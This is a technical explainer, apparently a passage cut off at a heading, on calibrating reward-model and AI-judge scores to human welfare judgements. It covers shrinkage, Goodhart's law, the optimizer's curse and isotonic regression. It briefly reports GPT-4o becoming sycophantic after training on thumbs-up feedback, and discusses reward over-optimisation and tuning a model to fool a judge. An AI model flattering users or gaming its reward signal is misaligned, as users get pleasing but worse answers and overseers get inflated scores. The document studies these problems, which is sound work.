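# Calibrating reward-model and AI-judge scores against human judgements of welfare

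## What is being calibrated, and against what?

In AI evaluation, calibration means converting an automatic score into an estimate of the judgement people would make. Developers rely on automatic scores because their systems produce far more text than anyone can read. To calibrate the scores, they ask people to judge a small sample of responses, work out how those judgements vary with the automatic score, and use that relationship to estimate judgements for the remaining responses. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes this as a lightweight map from raw scores to human-aligned ones, which the developer fits on a small labelled set without retraining the scoring system.

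Suppose a developer must say how good a new model is. The developer has 5,000 of its responses, each scored out of 10 by a language model (the grader), and can afford to have people rate a random 250 of them on the same scale. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the grader uses only three scores.

| Automatic score | Responses, of 5,000 | Rated by people, of 250 | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
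| 5 | 900 | 50 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 2,000 | 100 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 2,100 | 100 | 7.0 |

The 5,000 automatic scores average 7.48 and the 250 human ratings average 6.50. If people are the standard, 7.48 is about a point too high. Reporting 6.50 would be fair, but it would ignore the other 4,750 automatic scores, which carry some information. To use both sets, the developer calibrates the automatic scores by replacing every 5 with 5.5, every 7 with 6.5 and every 9 with 7.0, then averages over all 5,000 responses. The calibrated average is 6.53, slightly above 6.50 because the human sample happened to contain a smaller share of responses that scored 9 than the full set.

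In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on 300 patient records from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Grading the models along four dimensions required more than 10,000 evaluations. Panels of two specialists, at roughly $40 a case, provided 330 of these. A "jury" of three language models graded everything, and its scores averaged about one point below the panels' on a scale of 1 to 5. The team corrected the jury's scores with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the best least-squares fit. This raised every score, but none could rise above 5, so the spread between the best and worst systems shrank from 29% to 13%.

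### Reward models and AI judges

The responses being scored come from a policy, which is a model together with its prompt and settings. Each response receives a proxy score, S, usually from a reward model or an AI judge. A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses until it tends to give the preferred response the higher score. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade a response or compare two. Both are used in place of people because people are slow and expensive, and because training a chatbot on feedback can require scores for far more responses than any panel could read.

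Neither reward models nor AI judges give scores in units that people share. A reward model learns from comparisons, which would not change if the same amount were added to all its scores. A judge is given a scale that people wrote, but may use it quite differently from them. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared ratings from 33 judge configurations with those from American workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation. The workers used a nine-point scale on which 7 meant that a response was just good enough to use without edits.

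The judges' scores carried information about order. With ties counted as half, 25 of the 33 configurations agreed with the workers on at least 60% of pairs. But all 33 averages differed from the workers' average, and 29 were lower. The share of responses scored 7 or above ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across judges, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Even a judge that ranks responses perfectly can score them too low or too high. If a worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the order is the same, but three summaries are acceptable on the worker's ratings and none on the judge's.

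### From score to label to welfare

The human ratings in the opening case are reference labels, Y, the expensive labels to which the developer calibrates the proxy. The responses that have both an S and a Y make up the calibration sample. The developer ultimately wants to know how well the responses served the people they affect, and a person's considered assessment of that is a welfare judgement. Calibration closes only the gap between S and Y, so if the labels are wrong about welfare, a perfect calibration will reproduce the error.

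Much therefore depends on what the developer takes as Y. The easiest candidate to collect is an instant reaction such as a thumbs-up. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes such a signal as often useful. But in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (flattery and over-ready agreement) in check. OpenAI rolled the update back and admitted, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It had used the clicks for training, not as calibration labels, and it suspected that several changes had acted together. Still, a score calibrated to clicks would inherit any gap between how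 pleasing an answer is and how good it is.

A considered rating takes more effort but answers a better question. The workers, for example, judged whether a response was good enough to use without edits. Expert review is more thorough still; the Johannesburg specialists read the full record and agreed on their own diagnosis before they graded a model's. An outcome, such as whether the patient recovered or the customer came back, is closest to what people care about, but it takes time to observe and depends on many things besides the response.

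The label can also come from another AI model, as it does in most of the large tests so far. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated a small OpenAI model's scores to those of GPT-5, a stronger model that costs about 16 times as much to run as a judge. They intend the method for calibrating scores to human ratings or business outcomes, but their main experiment measured how well one model's scores predict another's. In this report, "human label" means a label given by a person.

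The choice of Y also determines which quantity is estimated accurately. Lyu and Thompson calibrated judges to the workers' average rating, then counted a response as acceptable if its calibrated score reached 7. For the median judge, the estimated share of acceptable responses was off by 10.7 percentage points, because predicted averages bunch together and too few reach 7. When they made Y a yes-or-no label for whether a response was acceptable, the error in the overall share fell to 0.1 points or less.

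### Noise and systematic error

Some of the error in a proxy score is uncorrelated noise, meaning it is unrelated to the response's true quality and to any feature that differs between policies. Bassett and colleagues ran their jury 30 times on each of three diagnoses. The diagnosis score varied from run to run by about a tenth of its mean, and in some cases the runs split equally between 3 and 4, with nothing in the diagnosis to explain which score a run produced. Such error largely cancels out in an average over thousands of responses, but it causes problems when someone selects the responses with the highest scores.

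Systematic error depends on a feature of the response. The standard example is length. Landesberg and Narayan note that AI judges often score longer responses higher, whatever their quality. If a new model writes longer answers than the old one, its scores will be too high on average, and scoring 50,000 responses instead of 5,000 will not correct this. A uniform severity, like the Johannesburg jury's missing point, is easier to correct because it shifts all scores equally, so any calibration removes it.

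Random errors can also be correlated with quality. If a judge marks answers right or wrong and errs on a random 20% of them, and 90% of the answers are right, it will pass 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Errors on right answers lower the count and errors on wrong answers raise it, but they do not cancel because there are far more right answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses this bias with a correction based on a labelled calibration set. A developer who knows the error rates on right and wrong answers can recover the true share with the standard correction: (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.9.

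### Two senses of "calibrated"

People use "calibrated" for two properties of a score. In the weaker sense, a score is calibrated if it is right on average over a set of responses. In the opening case, the automatic scores average 7.4 on the 250 rated responses and the human ratings average 6.5, so the developer could achieve this by subtracting 0.9 from every score. But a response that scored 9 would then score 8.1, above the 7.0 that people gave such responses, and one that scored 5 would score 4.1, below the 5.5 that people gave.

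A score is calibrated in the stronger sense if it is right on average at every value it takes. This requires the conditional expectation, E[Y|S], which is the average reference label among responses with a given proxy score. The calibration function, f, is the developer's estimate of it, and in the example f(5) = 5.5, f(7) = 6.5 and f(9) = 7.0. A score that is right on average at every value is also right on average over the whole set, but the reverse does not hold. The difference matters when the mix of scores changes. Suppose a second model scores 9 on 80% of its responses and 5 on the rest, with people's ratings at each score unchanged. Subtraction gives an average of 7.3, while f gives 6.7, which matches the average human rating.

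The weaker property is so easy to obtain that it provides little information about the judge. In Lyu and Thompson's data, a single constant fitted to the workers' labels, without a judge, matched the overall share of acceptable responses about as closely as the calibrated judges did.

A third usage of "calibration" concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right. The arithmetic is much the same, but the number comes from the answering model and describes that model's own chance of error. A chatbot's confidence may match its accuracy exactly while the judge that grades it scores every response a point too high.

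A calibration function describes the policy that produced the calibration sample, the base policy. Developers usually want to apply it to some other policy, the target policy, often a newer version of the same model. What matters then is the residual, Y − f(S, X), where X stands for any further features, such as length, that the function takes into account. Landesberg and Narayan show that the error in the calibrated estimate of a policy's average label is exactly that policy's average residual. Transport is the condition that this average is zero under the target policy π′:

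E_π′[Y − f(S, X)] = 0.

This condition again concerns an average over a set, so a policy can satisfy it even if f overrates the policy's long answers and underrates its short ones by amounts that cancel. A developer also cannot assume that the condition holds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one calibration across models by default and says evaluators should justify any sharing.

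### Goodhart's law

Developers also use the scores to select responses and train the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the policy itself to make high-scoring responses more likely, and uses KL divergence to measure how far its distribution of responses has moved from the base policy's. Over-optimisation is pushing the proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising.

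The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on an earlier essay by Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to conflate under that name.

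Noise in the score is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the score is true quality plus a random error, the top-scoring responses will tend to combine high quality with errors in their favour, so their quality will fall short of their scores by an amount that depends on how noisy the score is. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a judge whose scores track quality among 300-word answers may be useless among 3,000-word answers.

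In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. A developer who trained a model to add headings because good answers often had them would do the same. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (perhaps legendary) story of a cobra bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a supplier who knows which judge a customer uses could tune a model to that judge.

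The claim to test is that taking the conditional expectation corrects for regressional Goodhart but does not, by itself, correct for the extremal, causal or adversarial kinds. In the example, people rate responses that score 9 at 7.0 on average, and that average already accounts for the responses that reached 9 partly by luck. Choosing among the base policy's responses by S alone does not change the average label at a given S, so a developer who expects 7.0 from responses that score 9 will get it on average. Extremal Goodhart involves responses that were rare or absent in the calibration sample, where f is a guess. Causal and adversarial Goodhart change the relation between S and Y, so an f estimated beforehand no longer describes it.

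## Why does taking the conditional expectation remove noise?

The simplest model of a noisy proxy treats each score as the reference label plus an error:

S = Y + e.

We assume that e averages zero and is independent of Y, so knowing how good a response is doesn't help predict whether its score is too high or too low. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this model as its simplest example of a noisy reward model. Under these assumptions, the scores are right on average for responses of any given quality. For example, if people would rate every response in a set 7, the scores in that set average 7.

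Developers see the score and want to know the label, so they need the reverse. If labels of 7 and 8 are more common than labels of 10, the responses that scored 9 include more 7s and 8s that were scored too high than 10s that were scored too low. Their average label, E[Y|S = 9], is therefore below 9.

### Shrinkage towards the mean

How far below 9 the average falls depends on how noisy the score is. If Y and e are both normally distributed, a short derivation gives the exact amount. Let μ be the average label, and define

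λ = Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(e)).

Because e is independent of Y, the variance of S is Var(Y) + Var(e), and the covariance of Y with S is Var(Y). Now let R = (Y − μ) − λ(S − μ), which is the label's distance from the mean, less a fraction λ of the score's distance. The covariance of R with S is Var(Y) − λ(Var(Y) + Var(e)), which is zero by the definition of λ. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so R averages zero at every score, and therefore

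E[Y|S] = μ + λ(S − μ).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it keeps only a fraction λ of the score's distance from the mean. λ is 1 for a judge without noise, whose scores need no correction, and near 0 for a judge whose scores are almost all noise, in which case every response gets a prediction close to μ. If the labels average 6 and the errors vary as much as the labels do, λ is 0.5 and a score of 9 predicts a label of 7.5. Gao and colleagues prove the identity in an appendix and show that it holds approximately for small, bounded errors of any distribution if quality itself is normal.

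Other distributions of quality give a curve instead of a straight line. For normal errors with variance 1, Tweedie's formula gives the curve exactly. As *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* sets it out for genetic studies, in the notation used here, it is

E[Y|S = s] = s + d/ds log p(s),

where p(s) is the density of the scores. Where high scores become rarer as s rises, the slope of log p is negative and the correction is downwards. The formula needs no labels, since p comes from the scores alone, but it does need normal errors of known variance. Nobody can assume that of an AI judge, which is one reason to pay for labels. The general tendency is fairly robust all the same: Vaeth (2026), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proves that less precise signals pull the estimate closer to the mean for a broad class of symmetric distributions, of which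 the normal is only one member.

Independence between the error and the label matters more to the size of the correction. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and let the two have a covariance c. In the normal case λ then becomes

(Var(Y) + c) / (Var(Y) + Var(e) + 2c).

If c is negative enough, the coefficient exceeds 1. Suppose a judge bunches its scores so that each lies halfway between the average label and the response's own label. Its errors are then negative for good responses and positive for bad ones. With Var(Y) = 1, Var(e) is 0.25 and c is −0.5, so the coefficient is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. The conditional expectation doubles each score's distance from the mean, which undoes the bunching. Calibration therefore shrinks scores when independent noise has spread them out, but it can also expand them, as it does here.

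### The best predictor in the least-squares sense

All these formulas describe the same object, E[Y|S], which has a useful property whatever the distributions. Write m(S) for E[Y|S] and let g(S) be any other prediction of the label from the score. Then

E[(Y − g(S))²] = E[(Y − m(S))²] + E[(m(S) − g(S))²].

To see why, we can split Y − g(S) into Y − m(S) and m(S) − g(S) and square the sum. This gives the two terms on the right and a cross term, 2(Y − m(S))(m(S) − g(S)). Among responses with the same score, m(S) − g(S) is constant and Y − m(S) averages zero, so the cross term averages zero. The first term does not depend on g, and the second is smallest, at zero, when g equals m. The conditional expectation therefore has the smallest average squared error of all functions of the score.

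The proof does not assume that the error is additive, normal or independent of quality. Developers can therefore estimate m without modelling their judge's errors, by using least squares to fit a function of S to the labels in the calibration sample.

The gain can be large. Suppose Y and e are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Using the raw score as the prediction gives an average squared error of 1, the variance of e. This is no better than predicting 0 for every response, even though the raw score's correlation with the label is 0.71. Halving the score, as the shrinkage formula requires here, reduces the error to 0.5.

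The calibrated scores also have a lower variance than the labels (0.5 against 1). About 16% of responses have a label above 1, but only 8% have a calibrated score above 1. The same bunching distorted Lyu and Thompson's estimates of the share of acceptable responses.

### The best of a hundred

The difference between raw and calibrated scores is easiest to see when we select the response with the highest score. Suppose Y and e are still standard normal and we select from 100 responses. The scores have variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Because labels and errors have equal variance, each contributes an average of 1.77 to the winning score, even though the errors of all 100 responses average zero.

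| Responses drawn | Average winning score | Average label of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The calibrated score is S/2, which matches the label column in every row. It is accurate for winners on average but can be far from the label of any one winner. Among responses that score exactly 3.55, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.71, so roughly a third of the labels fall outside the range from 1.07 to 2.48.

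In this model, selecting for high scores still improves quality, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Gao and colleagues describe the optimisation as divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. They infer that if noise of this kind were the only problem, the average label would always rise with the score. In their experiments, where a larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people, the average label eventually fell, so either the noise was of another kind (heavy-tailed, for instance) or something besides noise contributed.

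### Test scores and the optimizer's curse

Psychologists met the same problem with examinations. In the 1920s Truman Kelley, an American specialist in educational measurement, proposed estimating a pupil's true score as

reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

Reliability is the fraction of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between pupils, the same quantity as λ. A pupil who scores 90 on a test with reliability 0.8, in a class that averages 60, has an estimated true score of 84. If the class sits an equivalent test the following week, the pupils who scored 90 will tend to average about 84. This is regression to the mean, which *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) gives as one name for the tendency of the largest estimates to overstate the quantities they measure.

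Testers often estimate reliability from the correlation between two equivalent tests. Running a judge twice and correlating its scores would capture only the noise that changes from run to run, which Bassett and colleagues measured by repeating their jury's gradings. If the judge misreads a response the same way both times, the misreading raises the correlation just as a real difference in quality would. A developer who used this correlation to avoid collecting human labels would therefore shrink the scores too little. Comparing scores with human labels captures both kinds of error.

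In business decisions, this problem is called the optimizer's curse. A consultant estimates the value of several options, and the client picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the client should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased. In its first example, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have standard normal errors. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and with ten options it averages 1.54, according to the passage reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). Since every option is worth zero, these averages are also the client's expected disappointment.

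The general proof compares the winner with the truly best option. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own true value. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so its excess averages zero, and the winner's excess must average zero or more.

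Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the client then picks the best option more often. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the client picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The paper originally reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler fixed in their *Correction to* the paper (2007). Errors that the options share do less harm, because they raise or lower all the estimates together.

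Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst states a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, uses Bayes' rule to find each option's average true value given the estimates, and chooses the option with the highest average. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. This is a serious objection, and *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all under selection. One answer is a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the whole collection of options. Smith and Winkler's paper took this approach, and so did a similar one published a year later, as an author of the later paper notes in the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026).

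With a calibration sample, developers can estimate the Bayesian average of Y given S, E[Y|S], more directly. They average the labels of responses with each score, without writing down a prior or a model of the noise. The prior is still implicit in the mix of responses that the base policy produced.

### Selection by score alone

As in the best-of-100 example, whenever a developer selects responses from one population by S alone, the average of E[Y|S] over the selected responses equals their average label.

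Let A be 1 for a response that the developer keeps and 0 for the others. Selecting by S alone means that, among responses with the same score, whether the developer keeps one has nothing to do with its label. At each score, the average of A × Y is therefore the fraction kept times m(S), which is also the average of A × m(S). Averaging over all scores gives

E[A × Y] = E[A × m(S)].

Dividing both sides by the overall fraction kept turns them into averages over the kept responses, which proves the result. The result holds whether the developer keeps the top 1%, the bottom half or every response that scored exactly 7. The rule may also involve chance, or comparisons with the scores of other responses, as long as those responses are independent draws from the population.

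Suppose the developer in the opening case keeps every response that scored 7 or 9. The 4,100 raw scores average 8.02, while the calibrated scores average 6.76. If the true average human rating is 6.5 for responses that scored 7 and 7.0 for those that scored 9, people would rate the kept responses 6.76 on average, the same as the calibrated average.

Breeders use the same reasoning when they choose animals by their records. *Inference about quantitative traits under selection* gives the standard predictor of genetic merit, which extends the shrinkage formula to many related animals, and shows that selecting on the records does not change this predictor. In *Selective Inference*, García Rasines describes the underlying principle as the traditional Bayesian view that an estimate that conditions on the data already conditions on any selection made from those data.

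Calibration does introduce one kind of bias. In the standard normal example, responses whose label is 2 have an average raw score of 2 but an average calibrated score of only 1. Calibration underrates excellent responses as a group and overrates terrible ones. Developers can accept this because they select responses by score, since they mostly don't see the labels.

The result requires a single population, so it no longer applies after a change of policy, even if the judge's errors stay the same. Suppose a new policy is better, so that its labels average 1 instead of 0, while the variances are unchanged. Its raw scores correctly average 1. The old calibration shrinks them halfway towards the old policy's average of 0, so the calibrated scores average 0.5, only half of the true improvement.

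The "by S alone" condition can fail even when the policy does not change. Best-of-n ranks responses within each prompt, so selection depends on the prompt as well as the score, and some prompts are harder than others. Suppose each label is the sum of a part common to all responses to a prompt and a part specific to the response, and that these two parts and the error are independent and normal, each with variance 1. A calibration fitted across all prompts has λ = 2/3. Within a prompt, the common part does not affect which response wins, so λ should be 1/2. If the developer keeps the best of 100 responses to each prompt, the winning scores average 3.55 and their labels average 1.77, but the calibration predicts 2.36. The developer could correct the forecast by adding the prompt's average score to the calibration as a feature, X.

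Finally, the result applies to the true conditional expectation, but developers have only an estimate of it, f. If they use f to choose among many policies, they tend to choose one that f overrates, so using f again to forecast how well that policy will do tends to give too high a forecast. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes this problem in decisions based on fitted models, with refugee matching as its case study. Developers can avoid it by basing the forecast on a fresh set of labels for the chosen policy.

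### A better forecast of the same choice

Calibration improves the forecast of the winner's label without changing which response wins. If f is strictly increasing, the response with the highest S also has the highest f(S). In the best-of-100 example, choosing by S/2 picks the same response as choosing by S, and its label still averages 1.77. Choosing by the labels themselves would have given 2.51. Noise in the score causes that loss of 0.74, and no transformation of the score can recover it, because f(S) contains no information that S lacks. Because rescaling preserves the ranking, Gao and colleagues could rescale their reward models after their experiments had finished and say that this "does not affect BoN [best-of-n] at all".

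This is consistent with Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided". Developers cannot avoid selecting partly for noise, even when they adjust their expectations to account for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that a Bayesian estimate removes the predictable disappointment but does not necessarily lead to a better outcome.

A better forecast still matters when the choice involves something other than the scored responses. Suppose a developer can use either the highest-scoring of 100 model responses or a human-written answer known to have a label of 2. The model response looks better on its raw score of 3.55, but its calibrated score of 1.77 correctly places it below the human answer. The forecast also affects how many responses are worth sampling, because going from 100 to 1,000 raises the winning score by 1.04 but the winner's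 label by only 0.52.

The human answer beats a higher number because its value is known without noise. The same can happen between two scored responses if their scores are unequally reliable. Take a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and suppose that a single run of a judge has noise with variance 2. One response scores 3 on a single run. Another averages 2 over eight runs with independent errors, which reduces the noise variance to 0.25. The shrinkage formula gives

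3 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 1.0 for the first response, and

2 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6 for the second.

The second response is the better choice despite its lower score. Smith and Winkler likewise note that their correction may change which option the analyst recommends. Here calibration adds information about how noisy each score is, which the developer has to supply as a feature X. A calibration based on S alone would treat both scores as equally reliable and prefer the response that scored 3.

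Even without such a feature, a very high score can be a sign of unreliability. Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the people with the most extreme results may not have the highest expected ability. For example, suppose a judge's noise has variance 0.25 on 90% of responses and variance 24 on the rest, and the developer cannot tell which are which. A score of 2 probably comes from the low-noise group and has an expected label of 1.45, while a score of 5 almost certainly comes from the high-noise group and has an expected label of only 0.21. Choosing by E[Y|S] would then pick better responses than choosing by S.

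Demski and Garrabrant give a starker case, in which the label is standard normal and the score is the label with 10 either added or subtracted, with equal probability. A score of 10 almost certainly means a label near 0, while a score of −8 means a label near 2. Out of 100 responses, choosing the highest raw score finds the best of the 50 or so that had 10 added, with an average label of about 2.2. Choosing the highest conditional expectation finds the best of nearly all 100, with an average label of about 2.5. Isotonic regression could not reproduce this curve or the previous one, because its predicted label never falls as the score rises.

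## How does isotonic regression estimate it from a small labelled sample?

In the opening case, the judge used only three scores, so the developer could average 50 or 100 human ratings at each. A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score. With 250 labels at 250 different scores, each average would be a single rating, noise included. To estimate E[Y|S], the developer has to combine labels from responses with similar scores. Calibration methods differ mainly in how they do this.

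Isotonic regression combines them by assuming that the average label never falls as the score rises. Among all functions f with that property, it finds the one that minimises the squared error on the calibration sample:

Σ (Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))², subject to f(s) ≤ f(t) whenever s ≤ t.

Without the constraint, f could pass through every label with zero error, but the constraint lets it follow the labels only where they rise and makes it average them where they don't.

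### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Suppose six responses, ordered from lowest to highest score, have labels 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. The standard algorithm starts with the labels as the fitted values and looks for violators, which are neighbours whose fitted values fall as the score rises. It replaces them with their average and repeats until none remain.

From left to right, 0.2 and 0.5 are in order, but 0.5 and 0.3 are not, so both become their mean, 0.4. The fourth label is also 0.4, and it stays because the constraint allows equal values. The next label, 0.8, is higher, but the 0.7 after it is lower, so those two become 0.75.

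| Step | Fitted values |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Pool 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Pool 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.75, 0.75 |

If the fourth label had been 0.1, the algorithm would have pooled it with the pair before it, giving the pair's value double weight: (2 × 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.3. Pooling like this lowers the block's value, so the algorithm must then compare the block with its left neighbour. Here 0.3 is still above 0.2, so the merging would stop.

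Pooling gives the best fit because two neighbours whose labels are in the wrong order must have equal fitted values. If the best fit gave the left one a strictly lower value than the right one, either the left value would be below its label or the right value would be above its label. Raising the left value slightly in the first case, or lowering the right value slightly in the second, would reduce the error while respecting the constraint, so the fit could not have been the best. The shared value with the least squared error is the average of the labels.

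We can also find the fitted values geometrically. If we plot the running total of the labels (0, 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4, 2.2, 2.9) against the number of responses and stretch a string tightly underneath the points, the string's slopes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.75 are the fitted values.

If several responses share a score, the developer first averages their labels and weights the average by the number of responses. In the opening case, the three averages already rise with the score, so isotonic regression leaves them unchanged.

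Berta, Bach and Jordan (2024), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, trace the algorithm to a 1955 paper by Ayer and colleagues. Zadrozny and Elkan applied it to the scores of machine-learning classifiers in 2002, a year after proposing averaging outcomes within fixed bins. Once the responses are sorted by score, the algorithm's running time grows linearly with their number.

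### Why the sample average is preserved

Each fitted value is the mean label of its block, so the fitted values and the labels have the same total in every block. In the example, the labels add up to 2.9, as do the fitted values (0.2 + 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.75), so both average 0.483. The fit is also calibrated in the stronger sense on the sample. For example, the responses with a fitted value of 0.4 have labels that average 0.4.

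The arithmetic of isotonic regression makes the calibrated scores match the labels' average, even if the original scores are useless. Bassett and colleagues report that their jury's calibrated scores had no average offset from the specialists' scores, and note that this was "by construction". Isotonic regression would also produce a rising staircase if the labels were random numbers unrelated to the scores, with no ties. The correct curve would be flat, but the expected number of steps would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about six for 250 labels.

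The calibrated average can be wrong on new data for several reasons. The sample average is uncertain. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 250 has a standard error of 0.095, so it will be off by more than 0.19 in about one sample in twenty. The curve also fits some of the noise in the labels. The new responses may also come from a policy whose responses receive different average labels at the same score.

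### How fast the estimate improves

Isotonic regression has no tuning parameter, since the labels determine the number of steps and their positions. But its accuracy improves slowly with the number of labels, n. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) shows that the average squared gap between the fitted curve and the best non-decreasing curve shrinks at the rate n^(−2/3). The typical gap shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the typical gap from the best straight line shrinks at the faster rate n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many.

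The result requires labelled responses that are independent random draws from the population of interest. Several responses to one prompt are not independent, so Landesberg and Narayan resample whole prompts when they estimate uncertainty. The average label at each score must also be bounded, and extreme labels must be rare enough. Ratings on a fixed scale satisfy both conditions, but customer spending might not, because a few people may spend thousands of times the average.

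Isotonic regression approaches E[Y|S] only if E[Y|S] never falls as the score S rises. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) calls this assumption the method's key limitation and offers a relaxed version. Developers can roughly check the assumption by averaging the labels within ranges of the score. Van der Laan and van der Laan did this for a reward model's scores on mathematics problems, where Y was whether the answer was correct. The share of correct answers rose across all twelve ranges, from 8% to 92%.

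The cube-root rate has appeared in earlier theory on isotonic calibration without causing much trouble. *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects*, a 2023 paper on predicting how much a treatment helps different people, has the same rate in its proof. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) points out that the calibration error does not depend on how many variables went into the original prediction, because calibration fits a curve to a single number. Calibrating a reward model is therefore a one-dimensional problem, even if the model has billions of parameters.

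Estimating a policy's average label is also easier than estimating the whole curve. Errors in the curve partly cancel in the average, and van der Laan and van der Laan prove that the remaining error shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error. In large samples, the calibrated average is so precise that knowing the best non-decreasing curve in advance would not improve it. Within the class of estimators they study, no other non-decreasing transformation of the score gives a more precise estimate.

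How much precision this adds depends on how well the score predicts the label. If n of the M responses are labelled, calibration makes the estimated average more precise, as if the variance of a single label, Var(Y), had fallen by (1 − n/M) × Var(f(S)). In the opening case, the calibrated scores have a variance of 0.3. If the ratings have a variance of 2.25, the reduction is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, or about 13%. The 4,750 unlabelled responses then add about as much precision as 36 extra human ratings.

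### The ends and the steps

The fit is least reliable at the lowest and highest scores. At the highest score, the fitted value is the largest of the averages of the last one, two, three or more labels. In the six-label example, these averages are 0.7, 0.75, 0.63 and then lower values, so the fitted value is 0.75. The largest of several noisy averages tends to be too high, as in the optimizer's curse. At the lowest score, the fitted value is the smallest of the averages of the first one, two, three or more labels, and it tends to be too low.

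The effect is severe for yes-or-no labels. Suppose people would accept 80% of the responses with scores near the top. The highest-scoring response in the sample then has an 80% chance of being acceptable, and if it is, the fitted value there is exactly 1. The calibration would then predict that people accept every response with a score that high. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) limits isotonic predictions to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. This avoids an infinite log loss when a prediction of 0 or 1 turns out wrong, but the predictions are still far too confident.

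A better remedy is to average neighbouring responses before fitting. Van der Laan and van der Laan grouped responses into bins of at least ten in their tests on real data. With an acceptance rate of 80%, the top value would then be 1 only if all ten responses in the last bin were acceptable, which happens about 11% of the time.

Scores outside the sample's range get the fitted value at the nearest end. If the highest labelled score is 9 and its fitted value is 7.0, a response that scores 12 also gets 7.0. This is safer than extending a trend without evidence, but the calibrated score stays at 7.0 whether responses above 9 get better or worse. Optimisation pushes responses into this region, where labels are scarce.

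The flat steps also create ties. In the six-label example, the second, third and fourth responses all have a calibrated score of 0.4, so a developer could not use f(S) to choose the best of the three. The developer can break the tie with the raw score, or draw straight lines between the fitted values, which removes ties between blocks but not within them. Berta and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, the steps do not reduce the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of ranking, on the calibration sample. This is because isotonic regression merges responses only where the labels conflict with the original order, and the measure counts a tie as half right.

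### Predicting each response from the others

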